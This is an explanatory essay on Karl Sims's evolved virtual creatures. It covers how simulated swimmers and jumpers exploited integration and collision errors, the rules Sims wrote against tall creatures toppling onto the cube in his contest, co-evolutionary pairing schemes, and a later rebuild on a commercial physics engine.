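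The maximum strength of an effector, or simulated muscle, depends on the larger cross-section of the two blocks it joins, so a tiny flipper on a large trunk could have a muscle sized for the trunk. Halving the flipper in every dimension divides its moment of inertia, or resistance to turning, by 32, so the same torque gives it 32 times the angular acceleration. If the torque acts like a spring, the square of the flipper's angular frequency, *ω*², also rises 32-fold. A flipper that swung once a second and gained 4.4% in energy per time step before being halved would gain 140% per step afterward.

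A controller can make a muscle act like a spring with one connection and no neurons. Sims let an effector take its signal directly from a joint-angle sensor. If the weight on that connection has the right sign, the effector pushes the joint back towards the middle, and pushes harder the further the joint has turned. Under the Euler method, a small disturbance could set such a joint twitching, with each swing larger than the last. The cap on the effector's strength would slow the growth, but wouldn't remove the error.

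To turn this energy into travel, a creature still needs an uneven stroke or a drag error that favours one direction. But a creature that already paddled a little could use the energy to paddle much harder than its muscles allowed. The rules against circling and gliding would not have prevented this, because a twitching swimmer can travel straight. Extra weight on late velocities would even have favoured a swimmer whose energy grew during the test.

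### The Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method

The simulator in Sims's 1994 papers uses the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method instead. Runge-Kutta methods calculate the rates of change at several points within a step and average them. The standard fourth-order version calculates them once at the start, twice at the midpoint and once at the end, and gives the midpoint values double weight. In the spring example, it would account for the limb's movement and the weakening pull during the first step.

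"Fourth-order" describes how fast the error shrinks. Halving the step divides the error made in one fourth-order step by about 32, but divides the error in one Euler step by only about four. For a limb on a spring, the standard fourth-order method multiplies the energy at each step by

1 − (*ωh*)⁶/72 + (*ωh*)⁸/576

At five swings per second and a time step of one thirtieth of a second, the limb loses about 1.6% of its energy per step, whereas the Euler method more than doubles the limb's energy. At two swings per second, the loss is less than 0.01%. A small loss makes a creature swim slightly worse than it should, so selection does not favor movements that cause it.

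Fehlberg's 1969 NASA report *Low-Order Classical Runge-Kutta Formulas with Stepsize Control*, written for heat-flow problems, added a way to check each step with little extra computation. The method calculates the rates of change six times. It combines the first five results into a fourth-order answer and all six into a more accurate fifth-order one. The difference between the two answers estimates the error, and if it is too large, the program can repeat the step with a smaller *h*.

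Methods of this kind need six calculations per step. By Fehlberg's count, the standard fourth-order method needed seven with the older check, which repeated two steps as one step of double length. His pair of formulas was a conventional choice by Sims's time. *Some practical Runge-Kutta formulas*, a 1986 paper, describes the pair as the one then regarded as "best" but argues that much better was possible.

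The repair depends on the smaller steps. Fehlberg's fourth-order formula differs slightly from the standard one. At a fixed step of one thirtieth of a second, with the more accurate of his two sets of coefficients, the limb in the 5 Hz example gains about 0.5% energy per step instead of losing it. This gain is far smaller than the Euler method's, but selection could still favour creatures that exploit it. Halving the step cuts the gain to about 0.01% per step.

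Sims's program typically took at most five steps per thirtieth of a second. With five steps, the 5 Hz limb gains only about 0.0002% in energy over that thirtieth, while the Euler method would still add 24%. Shorter steps also correct the drag on the 1-centimetre plate. A single standard fourth-order step would leave the plate moving 1.4 times as fast as before, but five shorter steps reduce its speed to 5% of the original, which is almost exactly right.

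The simulator computed fast movements in smaller time steps than slow ones, so twitching faster no longer produced a larger error. Fast twitching also made a creature slow to test. Five steps with six calculations each require 30 calculations of the creature's accelerations per thirtieth of a second, compared with one for a single Euler step. Because Sims didn't wait for the slowest tests before breeding, rapid twitchers probably missed more rounds of breeding than other creatures did.

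Creatures can exploit a variable time step if their bodies control its length. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots, evolved by Cheney and others, in a simulator that used smaller steps for bodies with more cells. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which made the step so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The force that pushed the cells back out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The experimenters raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the step was calculated. Sims's simulator chose its step from the estimated error in the motion, so a creature could not get a coarser simulation just by having fewer parts.

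Sims didn't publish how much numerical error he tolerated, so we can't calculate how much energy his creatures could still gain from it. But Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched the exploits, the creatures evolved ways of moving that didn't violate the laws of physics.

### Energy leaks and round-off

Sims's 1994 warning that creatures will "inevitably" exploit energy leaks also covers round-off errors, which come from storing numbers with a limited number of digits. The Euler method's error comes instead from the length of the time step, and would exist even if the computer had unlimited precision.

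Rounding is much harder to exploit. In arithmetic that keeps about seven significant digits, a single rounding changes a number by at most about six parts in a hundred million. A ten-second test in Sims's system took roughly 300 to 1,500 time steps. Even if each step added one such error in the creature's favour, the total would be less than 0.01%. Rounding can matter more when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, because the error is then large compared with the difference. Neither Sims nor Lehman and colleagues describe any of his creatures benefiting from rounding error.

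Computer arithmetic did produce a perfect score in another case that Lehman and colleagues collected. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some evolved programs created forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then treated the landing as putting no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

"Inevitably" is probably too strong for bugs in general, because a creature has to trigger a bug by chance before selection can favour exploiting it. The Euler error was unusually easy to find. It affected every swinging joint and grew steadily with speed, so each mutation that made a twitch a little faster could add a little more energy. Rounding errors fall in both directions and mostly cancel, so selection has much less to build on.

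The paddle-hitting creatures that Hayles mentions may have exploited a different fault than the twitching swimmers did, because collision errors depend on contact and a swimmer can twitch without touching itself.

Sims also suggested that future experiments could reward efficiency, for instance by dividing the distance a creature travelled by the energy it used. With a faulty simulator, this measure would make the problem worse, because a creature driven by numerical errors would seem to use almost no energy if the program counted only the energy supplied by the effectors.

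## Jumping: creatures that launched themselves by hitting their own bodies

Sims scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part above the ground, using either the maximum or the average over the whole test. Some creatures scored well by knocking two of their own blocks together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

Because the score depends on the height of a creature's lowest part, a tall creature that stays on the ground scores zero. Peter Krčah measured the centre of gravity instead in later jumping experiments, which opened a loophole: creatures could score simply by being tall.

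Measuring maximum height and measuring average height favour different jumps. Suppose one creature jumps 1 metre and then lies still, while another hops 10 centimetres continuously. The first creature has the greater maximum height, but over a ten-second test its average height is 6.0 centimetres and the hopper's is 6.7, so the hopper wins on average height.

Neither measure protects against a launch caused by a fault. A creature thrown to 4 metres scores four times as much as one thrown to 1 metre under the first measure, and eight times as much under the second, because it also stays in the air twice as long. Under the first measure, one bad time step could decide the result of the whole test, whereas a twitching swimmer needed its error to recur at step after step.

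### The corner contact

Lehman and colleagues trace the jumping to a fault in the code for "collision detection and response". When creatures hit themselves so that the corners of two body parts met "in a certain way", the error launched them into the air like "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". Lehman and colleagues don't say how the corners had to meet, how high the creatures went, or which of the two measures Sims was using.

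Corners can be hard for collision code to handle. When a corner strikes the middle of a flat face, the program can push the blocks apart at right angles to the face. When two corners meet, no single face sets the direction, so the program needs a rule for choosing one, and a tiny change in position can change the result. Corner-to-corner contacts are also rare, so a programmer who tests a simulator by dropping blocks on a floor might never see one. But a single run of Sims's system tested thousands of creatures flailing in different ways.

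### Why a real body cannot lift itself

When one part of a body pushes another, the second part pushes back equally hard in the opposite direction. The two forces add up to zero, so only outside forces can change the motion of the body's centre of mass. For a creature on land, these are gravity and the push of the ground.

A real jumper has to push on the ground with a force greater than its weight. A 1-kilogram creature weighs about 10 newtons. If it pushes down with 30 newtons while its body rises 10 centimetres, the extra 20 newtons do 2 joules of work, and it rises another 20 centimetres after its feet leave the ground.

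A creature can hit itself as part of a physically realistic jump. Suppose an arm makes up a fifth of the creature's mass and swings upwards at 5 metres per second until it strikes the body. The ground pushes harder on the feet while the arm speeds up, and the impact shares the arm's momentum with the rest of the body, so the whole creature moves up at 1 metre per second and rises about 5 centimetres. The impact dissipates four fifths of the arm's kinetic energy. But the creatures Lehman and colleagues describe gained height far out of proportion to the blow.

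### How the program handled contact

Sims's program first had to detect which blocks were touching. Twenty blocks make 190 pairs, and testing every pair at every step would be slow, so the program drew a simple box around each block and larger boxes around groups of blocks. If two groups' boxes didn't meet, it could skip every pair between them. Blocks whose boxes met might still not be touching, because a tilted stick fills little of the box around it, so the program tested those pairs exactly. It also checked for contact with the ground.

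Blocks joined to each other needed a special rule, because a limb attached to the surface of a trunk cuts into the trunk whenever it bends. Sims let connected blocks overlap but not swing right through each other. When the program tested for collisions between them, it ignored the half of the smaller block nearest the joint. A 40-centimetre limb could swing freely until its outer 20 centimetres hit the trunk, so even a creature of two blocks could hit itself. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the corners in the exploit belonged to directly connected blocks.

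A simulator that moves in steps usually detects a collision after it has happened. Baraff's course notes, *Physically Based Modeling* (1997), give the example of a falling particle that is above the floor at the start of a step and below it at the end. A limb moving at 6 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, so it could be deep inside another block before the program detected the collision. Sims's program shortened the step it had just taken until any new overlap was below a set tolerance. Sims didn't publish his tolerance, but 1 centimetre would require steps of a six-hundredth of a second for this limb.

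Once it had found a contact, the program pushed the blocks apart in one of two ways, depending on their speed. At high speeds it used an impulse, an instant change in the blocks' momentum. For two free blocks with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ that meet head-on at a closing speed *u*, the standard formula is

*J* = (1 + *e*) *u* / (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂)

Here *e* is the elasticity, from 0 for no bounce to 1 for a perfect bounce. The program adds *J* to one block's momentum and subtracts it from the other's, so the total stays the same.

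At low speeds the program used penalty springs, temporary springs that push overlapping blocks apart. *Realistic Haptic Rendering of Interacting Deformable Objects in Virtual Environments* (2008), a paper on simulating touch, gives the usual formula for such a force:

*f* = −*kδ* − *bδ̇*

The depth of the overlap is *δ*, and *δ̇* is its rate of change. The programmer chooses the stiffness *k* and the damping *b*, which is sometimes zero. According to the paper, the springs can become unstable if the program uses an explicit method, which calculates the next position from forces that are already known. Euler and Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg are both explicit methods.

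Springs work better for resting contact, and impulses for fast collisions. A 1-kilogram block resting on a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre sinks only 1 millimetre, and the spring holds it there without the endless tiny bounces that impulses would produce. If the same block lands at 6 metres per second, it sinks 6 centimetres and the bounce takes about 0.03 seconds. With steps of a thirtieth of a second, the program would calculate that bounce in roughly one step, which is far too few. Taylor and Massey mention only penalty springs when they describe Sims's contacts, but Sims's own description includes impulses.

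A stiffer spring allows less overlap but needs shorter time steps. *Asynchronous Variational Contact Mechanics* (2010) describes a scheme that adds stiffer and stiffer springs as two surfaces approach. To keep the energy right, the fourth spring needs a time step an eighth as long as the first one's. Using only the first few springs would save computing time, but the blocks could then pass into each other.

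*Penalty-based Numerical Representation of Rigid Body Interactions* (2021) points out that bodies can also overlap under constraints that strictly forbid it, once a computer applies those constraints numerically. Engineers still judge simulators by this error. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) compares two engines by dropping piles of small cubes, spheres and other shapes onto a box and recording how deeply they sink into one another. Its time step is 0.002 seconds, about a seventeenth of Sims's longest usual step.

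### Two ways to get a free launch

In a simulator, the two forces in a contact are equal and opposite only if the program makes them so. A faulty program might calculate the push on each block separately, at right angles to the nearest face of the other block. If the blocks are tilted relative to each other, the two pushes don't cancel, and the leftover force acts on the creature as if it came from outside. A leftover upward force of 100 newtons, lasting a thirtieth of a second, would throw a 1-kilogram creature about half a metre into the air. The creature could gain height this way even if it was already off the ground.

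The other possibility is an overlap that the program finds late. Normally, a limb that presses into a penalty spring has to do work to compress it, and the spring gives back at most that much energy. If the limb is already deep inside another block when the program first notices, the spring appears fully compressed and nothing has paid for its energy. A spring of stiffness *k* compressed by *δ* holds ½*kδ*² of energy. With 10,000 newtons per metre and an overlap of 5 centimetres, that is

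½ × 10,000 × 0.05² = 12.5 joules

which is enough to lift 1 kilogram by about 1.3 metres. The stiffness here is an illustration, since Sims didn't publish his. The table uses the same spring for other overlaps.

| Overlap when first noticed | Closing speed that covers it in 1/30 s | Free energy | Height it could lift 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 J | 5 cm |
| 2 cm | 0.6 m/s | 2 J | 20 cm |
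| 5 cm | 1.5 m/s | 12.5 J | 1.3 m |
| 10 cm | 3.0 m/s | 50 J | 5.1 m |

A 100-gram limb moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 0.11 joules of kinetic energy, so in the third row the creature gets back over a hundred times the energy it put in.

These heights are upper limits, because a late overlap adds energy without adding momentum. In mid-air, the spring would drive the two blocks apart without changing the path of their centre of mass. To jump, the creature needs one block resting on the ground, which holds that block in place while the spring throws the other upwards. The joint then pulls the lower block along. Reaching the full 1.3 metres requires nearly all the mass to be in the upper block. If the two blocks weigh half a kilogram each, the jerk at the joint wastes half the energy and the creature rises about 64 centimetres. Cheney's soft robots didn't need a second body part, because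 they sank into the ground and it pushed them back up.

Either fault could have produced Sims's grasshoppers. The detail about corners fits mismatched forces somewhat better, because a late overlap can happen in any fast collision, not only those at corners.

Sims's published contact rules would limit how far parts could overlap before the program responded. With a tolerance of 1 centimetre, the spring in the example could add no more than half a joule per contact, and fast collisions would produce an impulse instead of a spring force. But shorter time steps wouldn't fix mismatched forces, because the same error would occur in every step.

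### Blocks that overlap at the start

Random genotypes often grow bodies with overlapping blocks, for example when two thick legs attach close together. Such a creature would begin its test like a compressed spring, so in the jumping test it could fly up in the first simulation step without a working controller, much as a tower could score for speed by falling over.

Sims's overlap check prevented this. The short simulation before the fitness test lets the blocks push apart and release stored energy.

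Sims presents this as a routine check of whether a body is workable, and doesn't say that an exploit prompted it. The check couldn't have stopped the corner exploit, because those creatures could start with all their blocks apart and bring them together during the test.

### The creatures with paddles

The momentum bug that Hayles reports, which let creatures move by hitting themselves with their own paddles, could be the same fault. If the collision code pushed two touching blocks with unequal forces, a programmer could fairly call it either a collision bug or a momentum bug. It might throw a creature upwards on land or drive one forwards in water. But Hayles doesn't mention corners or jumping, or say whether the creatures were on land or in water, and Lehman and colleagues don't mention paddles. Sims's simulator may have had two bugs that let creatures move by hitting themselves.

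The word "momentum" would favour mismatched forces over a late overlap if Hayles was repeating a technical explanation exactly, but a single word in an essay about narrative is weak evidence. She repeats the report almost word for word in *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005), again without naming a source for the detail. In her notes, she thanks Nicholas Gessler, who obtained the videotape from Sims and discussed the ideas with her for years. She credits him with pointing out the behaviour of one of the creatures that competed for the cube, but gives no such credit for the paddles. She also refers readers to an online interview with Sims. The detail could have come from Gessler, the videotape or the interview, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether she and Lehman and colleagues are describing the same fault or two different ones.

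### The repair and the jumpers that remained

Sims couldn't fix this exploit by changing the fitness measure, since the creatures actually reached the heights the program recorded. He could have disqualified any creature that touched itself, but that would also have ruled out legitimate jumps in which an arm strikes the body.

Lehman and colleagues report only that the exploits "were patched". Nobody has published the faulty code or the change that fixed it. The shortened time step and the mixture of impulses and springs may have been part of the fix, or they may have been in the program from the start.

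A programmer can look for mismatched forces by turning off gravity, drag and the ground, letting a creature hit itself, and checking whether its centre of mass starts to move. An overlap detected late would not move the centre of mass, so the programmer would also have to check whether the creature gained more energy than its effectors supplied.

Sims's video has a segment on jumping. This task produced fewer strategies than swimming and walking. Sims didn't explain why, but part of the reason may be that jumping was measured by maximum height, which depends mostly on one hard push against the ground, while a swimmer or walker can cover distance with many kinds of repeated stroke or step.

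## Competing for the cube: rules written against falling

Sims tested each creature alone for swimming, walking and jumping. For his competition experiments, he put two creatures on simulated land with a cube between them, so each creature's score depended partly on its opponent. He hoped this would produce more complex and interesting behaviour than a fixed target would. But a tall body could win the cube by falling on it, so he wrote two of the contest's rules to discourage that.

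### The contest and its score

The cube starts in the centre of the world, and the creatures start on the ground on opposite sides of it. The program turns one of them through 180 degrees, so the cube lies in the same direction from a creature whichever side it starts on. The contest lasts eight seconds of simulated time. If neither creature moves for a full second, the program stops early and computes the scores.

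Only the final positions count. For each creature, the program measures the distance from the cube's centre to the nearest point on the creature's surface. If these distances are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first creature's fitness is

*f*₁ = 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

and the second creature's is the same with the distances swapped. Distances of 1 and 3 give scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and equal distances give 1.0 each. The two scores always add up to 2.

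A creature's score reflects both whether it wins and by how much, and the margin depends only on the ratio of the two creatures' distances from the cube. If the creature at distance 1 moves in to 0.5, its score rises from 1.5 to about 1.71. If it instead pushes its opponent from 3 out to 6, its score rises by the same amount. A creature can therefore gain as much by fighting off its rival as by getting closer to the cube.

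When both creatures touch the cube, Sims wanted the one that surrounds it more to win. The program approximates this by shortening a creature's distance further if it touches the side of the cube opposite its own centre of mass, so hooking an arm around the back earns a bonus that leaning on the front doesn't. Sims didn't publish the size of the bonus. If both creatures were at a distance of 0.5 and the bonus halved one distance, the scores would be 1.33 and 0.67 instead of a tie.

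Sims gave the creatures photosensors for two colours of light so that they could find the cube and each other. One colour shines from the cube and the other from the opponent's centre of mass. The simulator has no shadows, so a creature can sense the cube even when its opponent is in the way.

### Why a tower could win

If every creature started 3 metres from the centre of a cube 1 metre wide, a thin tower 3 metres tall could topple onto it. The tower would take about 2.4 seconds to fall from a lean of one degree. A creature crawling at 0.1 metres per second would cover only 0.8 metres in the whole contest and would lose to the tower 0.37 to 1.63.

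Sims called this strategy "inelegant". He wrote that his rules helped prevent it, but that doesn't establish that he had seen it in the contest. Hayles reports that exceptionally tall creatures evolved in the competitions and won by falling on the cube before their opponents could reach it. She cites the page on which Sims explains the rule, but that page doesn't describe any such creatures. Lehman and colleagues report only the toppling walkers. Sims probably saw towers fall on the cube, or at least expected them to after his experience with walking, but Hayles's account is weak evidence that he saw it happen.

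Sims's first defence was to let each creature settle under gravity before placing it in the arena, much as he did for walking. Flat-based towers could still stay upright through this step and then tip themselves over, but his other defence, a starting zone, made that less rewarding.

### The slanted starting zone

Each creature starts behind a diagonal plane that meets the ground at the end nearest the cube and slopes up and away from it. The program wedges the creature under the plane until it touches both the plane and the ground, so taller creatures have to start further back.

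The effect on a toppling tower depends on the angle *α* between the plane and the ground. A thin tower of height *h* has to stand *h*/tan *α* behind the front edge. If its foot stays in place as it falls, its tip lands a distance *h* in front of the foot. Measured from the front edge towards the cube, the tip lands at

*h* − *h*/tan *α*

At 45 degrees, tan *α* is 1 and the two terms cancel, so the tip lands on the front edge whatever the tower's height. Height still helps if the plane is steeper, but hurts if it is shallower.

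| Height of tower | Plane at 30° | Plane at 45° | Plane at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m short of the edge | at the edge | 0.8 m past it |
| 5 m | 3.7 m short | at the edge | 2.1 m past |
| 10 m | 7.3 m short | at the edge | 4.2 m past |

If the front edge of a 60-degree plane were 2 metres from the cube's centre, a tower about 4.7 metres tall could still hit the centre from behind the plane.

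Sims's paper doesn't give the angle. When Miconi and Channon rebuilt the contest in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, they used 45 degrees so that creatures could not gain an undue advantage from their height.

At that angle, a tall creature that doesn't fall does badly. A 5-metre tower stands 5 metres behind the edge. If the edge is 1 metre from the cube's centre and a flat opponent lies motionless at the edge, the tower loses 0.29 to 1.71. A tower that somersaults after landing, as some of the walkers did, could still travel past the edge.

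The plane handicaps tall creatures but not long ones. A long body lying flat can start with its front end at the edge, however far it extends behind. If it swings its rear end up and over its front end, it reaches its full length towards the cube. This requires lifting most of its own weight, which Sims's cap on effector strength makes hard for a large body. An arm folded back along the trunk gives a similar reach with less work, because the creature lifts only the arm.

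### Creatures that still fell forward

Some of the creatures Sims describes still got to the cube by falling forward, reaching out as they fell and landing on top of it. The narration of his film, transcribed on the education site Complexity Explorer, mentions others that "simply unfolded onto the cube".

Whether this is the same exploit as in the walking test depends on what Sims wanted. In the walking test he wanted creatures that could move over land, and a creature that toppled over scored for speed without being able to do so. Lehman and colleagues compare such cheats to obeying the letter of a law while ignoring its spirit. In the contest, Sims wanted a creature to control the cube, and a creature lying on top of the cube does control it, so the only possible objection is to how it got there.

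Sims objected to strategies that used only potential energy. A creature that raises an arm and drops it on the cube has used its effectors to gain the height, so its strategy seems legitimate. A flat-based tower that tips itself over is much closer to the original exploit.

Sims doesn't say how much energy his falling creatures supplied themselves. But he lists them alongside the crawlers and walkers without objection, and they reached out as they fell, which a rigid tower could not do. Most of them were probably using a strategy he accepted.

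Sims describes an evolved creature of three blocks that rolled over the ground by moving its two arm-like appendages in a repeating cycle. This tumbling is a gait because it repeats, although a single frame of it could look like a fall.

### Choosing the opponents

A creature's score could also depend on which opponent it happened to face, since a poor creature can score well against a worse one. Sims compared several ways of pairing creatures. The table shows how many contests each method would need per generation for a single population of 300.

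| Pairing | Contests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every creature against every other | 44,850 | Too slow |
| Random pairs | 150 | Scores depend heavily on the opponent drawn |
| Knockout tournament | 299 | A good creature can meet a better one early |
| Every creature against the previous generation's best | 299 | The best creature's strategy can change suddenly |

He also considered giving each creature several random opponents, which reduces the effect of luck but requires more contests.

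A run of 100 generations with a population of 300 took about four hours on 32 processors. If each generation in that run had 299 contests, having every creature compete against every other would have taken 150 times as long, or about 25 days.

Sims preferred to test every creature against the previous best. The scores are comparable because every creature faces the same opponent, and that opponent has already proved competent. The contest has no overall measure of success, so he judged the results by eye and found that this pairing gave the most "interesting" ones.

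Most of Sims's runs used two species. Creatures bred within their own species and competed only against the other species' champion. He found that two species tended to produce more interesting interactions than one.

Miconi and Channon, who call Sims's pairing the "Last Elite Opponent" method, explain another advantage of recording more than wins and losses. Suppose species A improves so quickly that all its creatures beat every creature in B. If only wins and losses counted, all of B's creatures would score equally badly, so selection could not favor any of them and B would drift at random. Miconi and Channon ran into this problem in early versions of their own algorithm, which paired creatures from the two species and counted defeats.

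Sims's method avoids this problem because the score measures how badly a creature loses. A creature in B that loses with 0.5 has more offspring than one that loses with 0.2, even though neither has ever won. Their scores are comparable because both faced the same opponent.

The method's weakness is that a single contest can decide the champion. Miconi and Channon saw creatures become champion through a lucky action that would usually fail, such as just managing to scrape the box away. The whole opposing species then had to adapt to a champion that might not be very good.

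### Fitness over 100 generations

Sims plotted the scores of the best creatures in two competing species over 100 generations, for four runs. In one run, a species found an effective strategy fairly early and its rival never evolved a way to counter it. The other three runs had more interaction between the species.

In Sims's experiments, some species evolved a fairly successful strategy within 10 or 20 generations, while others took many generations to reach the cube at all. In some runs the lead changed many times, and in others one species stayed ahead with only temporary challenges.

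These curves show who was winning but not how good the creatures were. Two creatures that never move can tie at 1.0, and so can two excellent ones. If both species improve at the same rate, their curves stay flat.

In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty with soft robots that wrestled for the centre of an arena. A robot's score was the share of time it spent closer to the centre than its opponent, so even a robot that stood still could do well against a bad enough rival. To compare quality, the researchers had to hold a separate tournament and measure how fast the robots moved.

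A species can also get worse overall while still scoring well against its current opponents. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon ran a version of the cube contest for 500 generations, saved about every tenth champion from each species, and played the two sets against each other. In one run, the eleventh saved champion of one species could beat all 50 from the other. Selection nevertheless replaced it with a creature that did even better against the current opponent. The other species then evolved a counter-strategy and had taken the lead by the twelfth saved champion, although the discarded champion could have beaten these new opponents.

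Winning every match within a run was also weak evidence of general ability. Some undefeated champions did much worse than others against champions from different runs.

Sims made a similar comparison by collecting the best creatures from many runs and having them compete against each other. Many faced kinds of opponents that had never appeared during their own evolution.

### Strategies and counter-strategies

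Some creatures reached the cube by stretching out an arm, others by crawling like inchworms or rolling, and a few by walking on leg-like appendages. The runs were often most interesting when both species could reach the cube, because selection then favoured creatures that could also deal with a rival.

Some creatures pushed their opponent away. One arm-like creature jabbed at its opponent before curling around the cube, and a larger creature nudged the cube aside and pinned its smaller opponent down. According to the film's narration, tumbling towards the cube came first, then a creature that blocked its opponent, and later one that climbed over the obstacle.

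Others covered the cube with their arms so that the opponent couldn't get at it.

Several two-armed creatures batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. Suppose the cube moves 2 metres and the creature holds it 0.5 metres away. An opponent that arrives at the cube's old position is then 2 metres from it and loses by 0.4 to 1.6. If both had reached the cube where it stood, they might have tied. Batting and catching the cube was the most successful strategy in the final group, and the overall winner did it faster than the rest.

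The winner only narrowly beat a single-armed creature that pushed the cube aside and followed it using its photosensors. If an opponent moved the cube, the arm groped towards the new position. Most other creatures made the same movements whatever their opponent did. Sims suggested that evolving against many species might reward adaptable creatures more, because no fixed routine would beat them all.

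A strategy that easily beat one opponent could fail against another. One large creature could walk away with the cube and win by a wide margin, but it was slow to reach it and tended to lose to faster rivals. Such results can make it impossible to rank creatures in a single order, since A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A.

A crab-like creature walked well but continued past the cube and over its opponent. Under the scoring rule, a creature like this could win without holding the cube. If it finished 4 metres from the cube and had shoved its opponent to 5 metres from the cube, it would win by 1.11 to 0.89. Sims doesn't report that any creature exploited this, and an opponent that reached the cube would beat such a creature.

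### When an opponent can exploit a weakness

A loophole in a fixed test stays open until the experimenter closes it, but in the contest the other species may evolve a way to close it. Ray (1996), in *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures*, points out that the opponent's evolving form helps determine fitness, and that much of the fitness measure is therefore not something Sims specified. Ray considered this closer to natural selection than the other tasks were.

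A tower that falls on the cube could become vulnerable to faster opponents. A 10-metre tower takes about four seconds to fall from a one-degree lean, so an opponent that reached the cube in three could move it out of the way. Early in a run, though, no opponent is that fast, and towers could take over one species before the other evolved anything quick enough to beat them. Sims therefore still had good reason to write his rules against falling.

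Competition can also favour crude tricks over skilled behaviour. Miconi and Channon found creatures that moved well only while their opponent was in an expected position, because their gait had come to depend on a signal from the sensor that tracked it. An opponent could beat them by staying still or falling on its side. That opponent then became champion, however poorly it did against anyone else, and the other species had to adapt to it. Miconi and Channon greatly reduced the problem by removing some of the sensors and making selection harsher.

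Opponents that keep improving create selection pressure for skills that aren't explicitly part of the score. Anne and colleagues evolved some wrestling robots against a fixed set of random opponents and others against rivals that were also evolving. The second method produced faster robots, although the score never measured speed directly. Once a robot easily beats slow opponents, getting faster brings no extra reward unless the opponents are getting faster too.

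Competition offers no such protection against a fault in the simulator. Both creatures move under the same simulated physics, so an error that gives one free energy is also available to the other. If one species evolved a way to push harder than its effectors should have allowed, its opponent's best response might be to exploit the same error.

The relative score would also make the fault harder to notice. A swimmer driven by numerical error stands out because it moves impossibly fast. In the contest, a creature holding the cube 0.5 metres away scores 1.75 if its opponent is 3.5 metres from the cube, and only about 2.0 if a collision error has thrown the opponent 300 metres away. If both species exploited the error equally well, their scores would still average 1.0.

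Sims's method of saving computing time may have removed some of these creatures by accident. In the competition version, the program suspended the slowest few simulations at the end of each generation and gave those creatures a fitness of zero. Creatures that twitched rapidly or had complicated bodies were slow to simulate, so they risked elimination even if they were winning.

Sims doesn't report any energy exploit in the contest, but designers of later contests have written rules against such exploits. In Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues' *ArtifactArena* (2026), AI models design robots that try to push each other off a platform. The program strips out any physics settings that a model includes in its design, and a robot loses if its body drives the simulated forces to infinity. That rule doesn't disqualify a robot that gets a little extra push from an error. Some robots also used height to their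 advantage, raising their centre of mass in the last seconds of a stalemate to win a tie-break.

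## The first rebuild on a commercial physics engine, 1999 to 2000

In 1999 and early 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs. Both worked for MathEngine, an Oxford company that licensed physics engines to game developers. A physics engine is ready-made software for simulating moving bodies. According to MIT Technology Review, MathEngine employed 50 physicists, mathematicians and programmers when it was two years old.

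Few people had tried to repeat Sims's work by then. Taylor and Massey suggest that others lacked the computing power or were put off by the difficulty of writing physics code that was both accurate and fast. Ray reports in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* that Sims said the physics was the hardest part of the program to write and used more than 95% of the processing time.

Taylor and Massey rewarded creatures for moving, much as Sims had, so cheats that exploited the fitness measure could return. The commercial engine would not have the particular bugs in Sims's simulator, so creatures could exploit the physics only if the new engine had faults of its own.

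### What they kept and what they changed

Taylor and Massey kept Sims's directed graph as the genotype, his types of neuron, a population of 300 and runs of 50 to 100 generations. The best fifth still survived unchanged, and the program made children by copying, crossover and grafting in the same proportions as Sims's. The main differences were in the bodies and the physics.

| | Sims | Taylor and Massey |
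|---|---|---|
| Body parts | Rectangular blocks | Cylinders with rounded ends |
| Joints | Seven types | Ball and socket |
| Effectors | Apply a force or torque | Turn the joint towards a target angle |
| Water drag | Proportional to speed | Proportional to speed squared |
| Usual time step | At most 1/30 s, adjusted to the error | 1/20 s |
| Length of test | About 10 s | 10 to 50 s |
| Time for a run | About 3 hours on 32 processors | 4 to 8 hours on one PC |

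They chose rounded cylinders because the program could check them for collisions much faster. Two rounded cylinders touch when the distance between their central lines is less than the sum of their radii. The cylinders also have no corners, so the corner contact that launched Sims's jumpers could not occur.

The new effectors used a standard control rule:

torque = *k* × (target angle − current angle) − *d* × (speed of turning)

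The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't keep overshooting. The neurons supply the target. In early experiments, useful movements evolved much faster with these effectors, probably because a controller only had to produce a rhythm of angles, while the control rule set the forces.

Taylor and Massey's squared drag also made swimming easier. It let a paddle that always faced the same way produce net thrust by moving faster in one direction than the other, which didn't work under Sims's rule. If a cylinder sweeps back sideways at 2 metres per second and returns at 1, the drag on the fast stroke is four times as strong and lasts half as long, so the fast stroke gives twice the push.

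They usually limited creatures to between 4 and 10 parts, with 5 to 8 controller components in each. They also made the program pick oscillators more often than other neurons when it created random controllers, which raised the chance of rhythmic movement.

### How the engine held a body together

Sims's program described a creature by the position of its root block and the angles of its joints. The creature's blocks could not separate, because no set of joint angles describes detached blocks. MathEngine treated each part as a free object and calculated the forces needed to hold the joints together at every step.

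For example, Sims's scheme needs 18 numbers to describe the position of five cylinders linked by four ball-and-socket joints, six for the root and three for each joint. MathEngine's scheme needs 30, six for each part, and the joints impose 12 conditions on them. A constraint solver finds the forces that keep these conditions satisfied, which mathematicians call Lagrange multipliers.

A case with one joint shows the idea. A part of 1 kilogram and a part of 4 kilograms must move together along a line, and a force of 10 newtons pulls the lighter one. The solver needs a joint force *λ* that gives both parts the same acceleration:

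(10 − *λ*) / 1 = *λ* / 4

The answer is 8 newtons, and both parts accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. In a larger body, the force at each joint affects the forces at neighbouring joints, so the solver has to find them all together.

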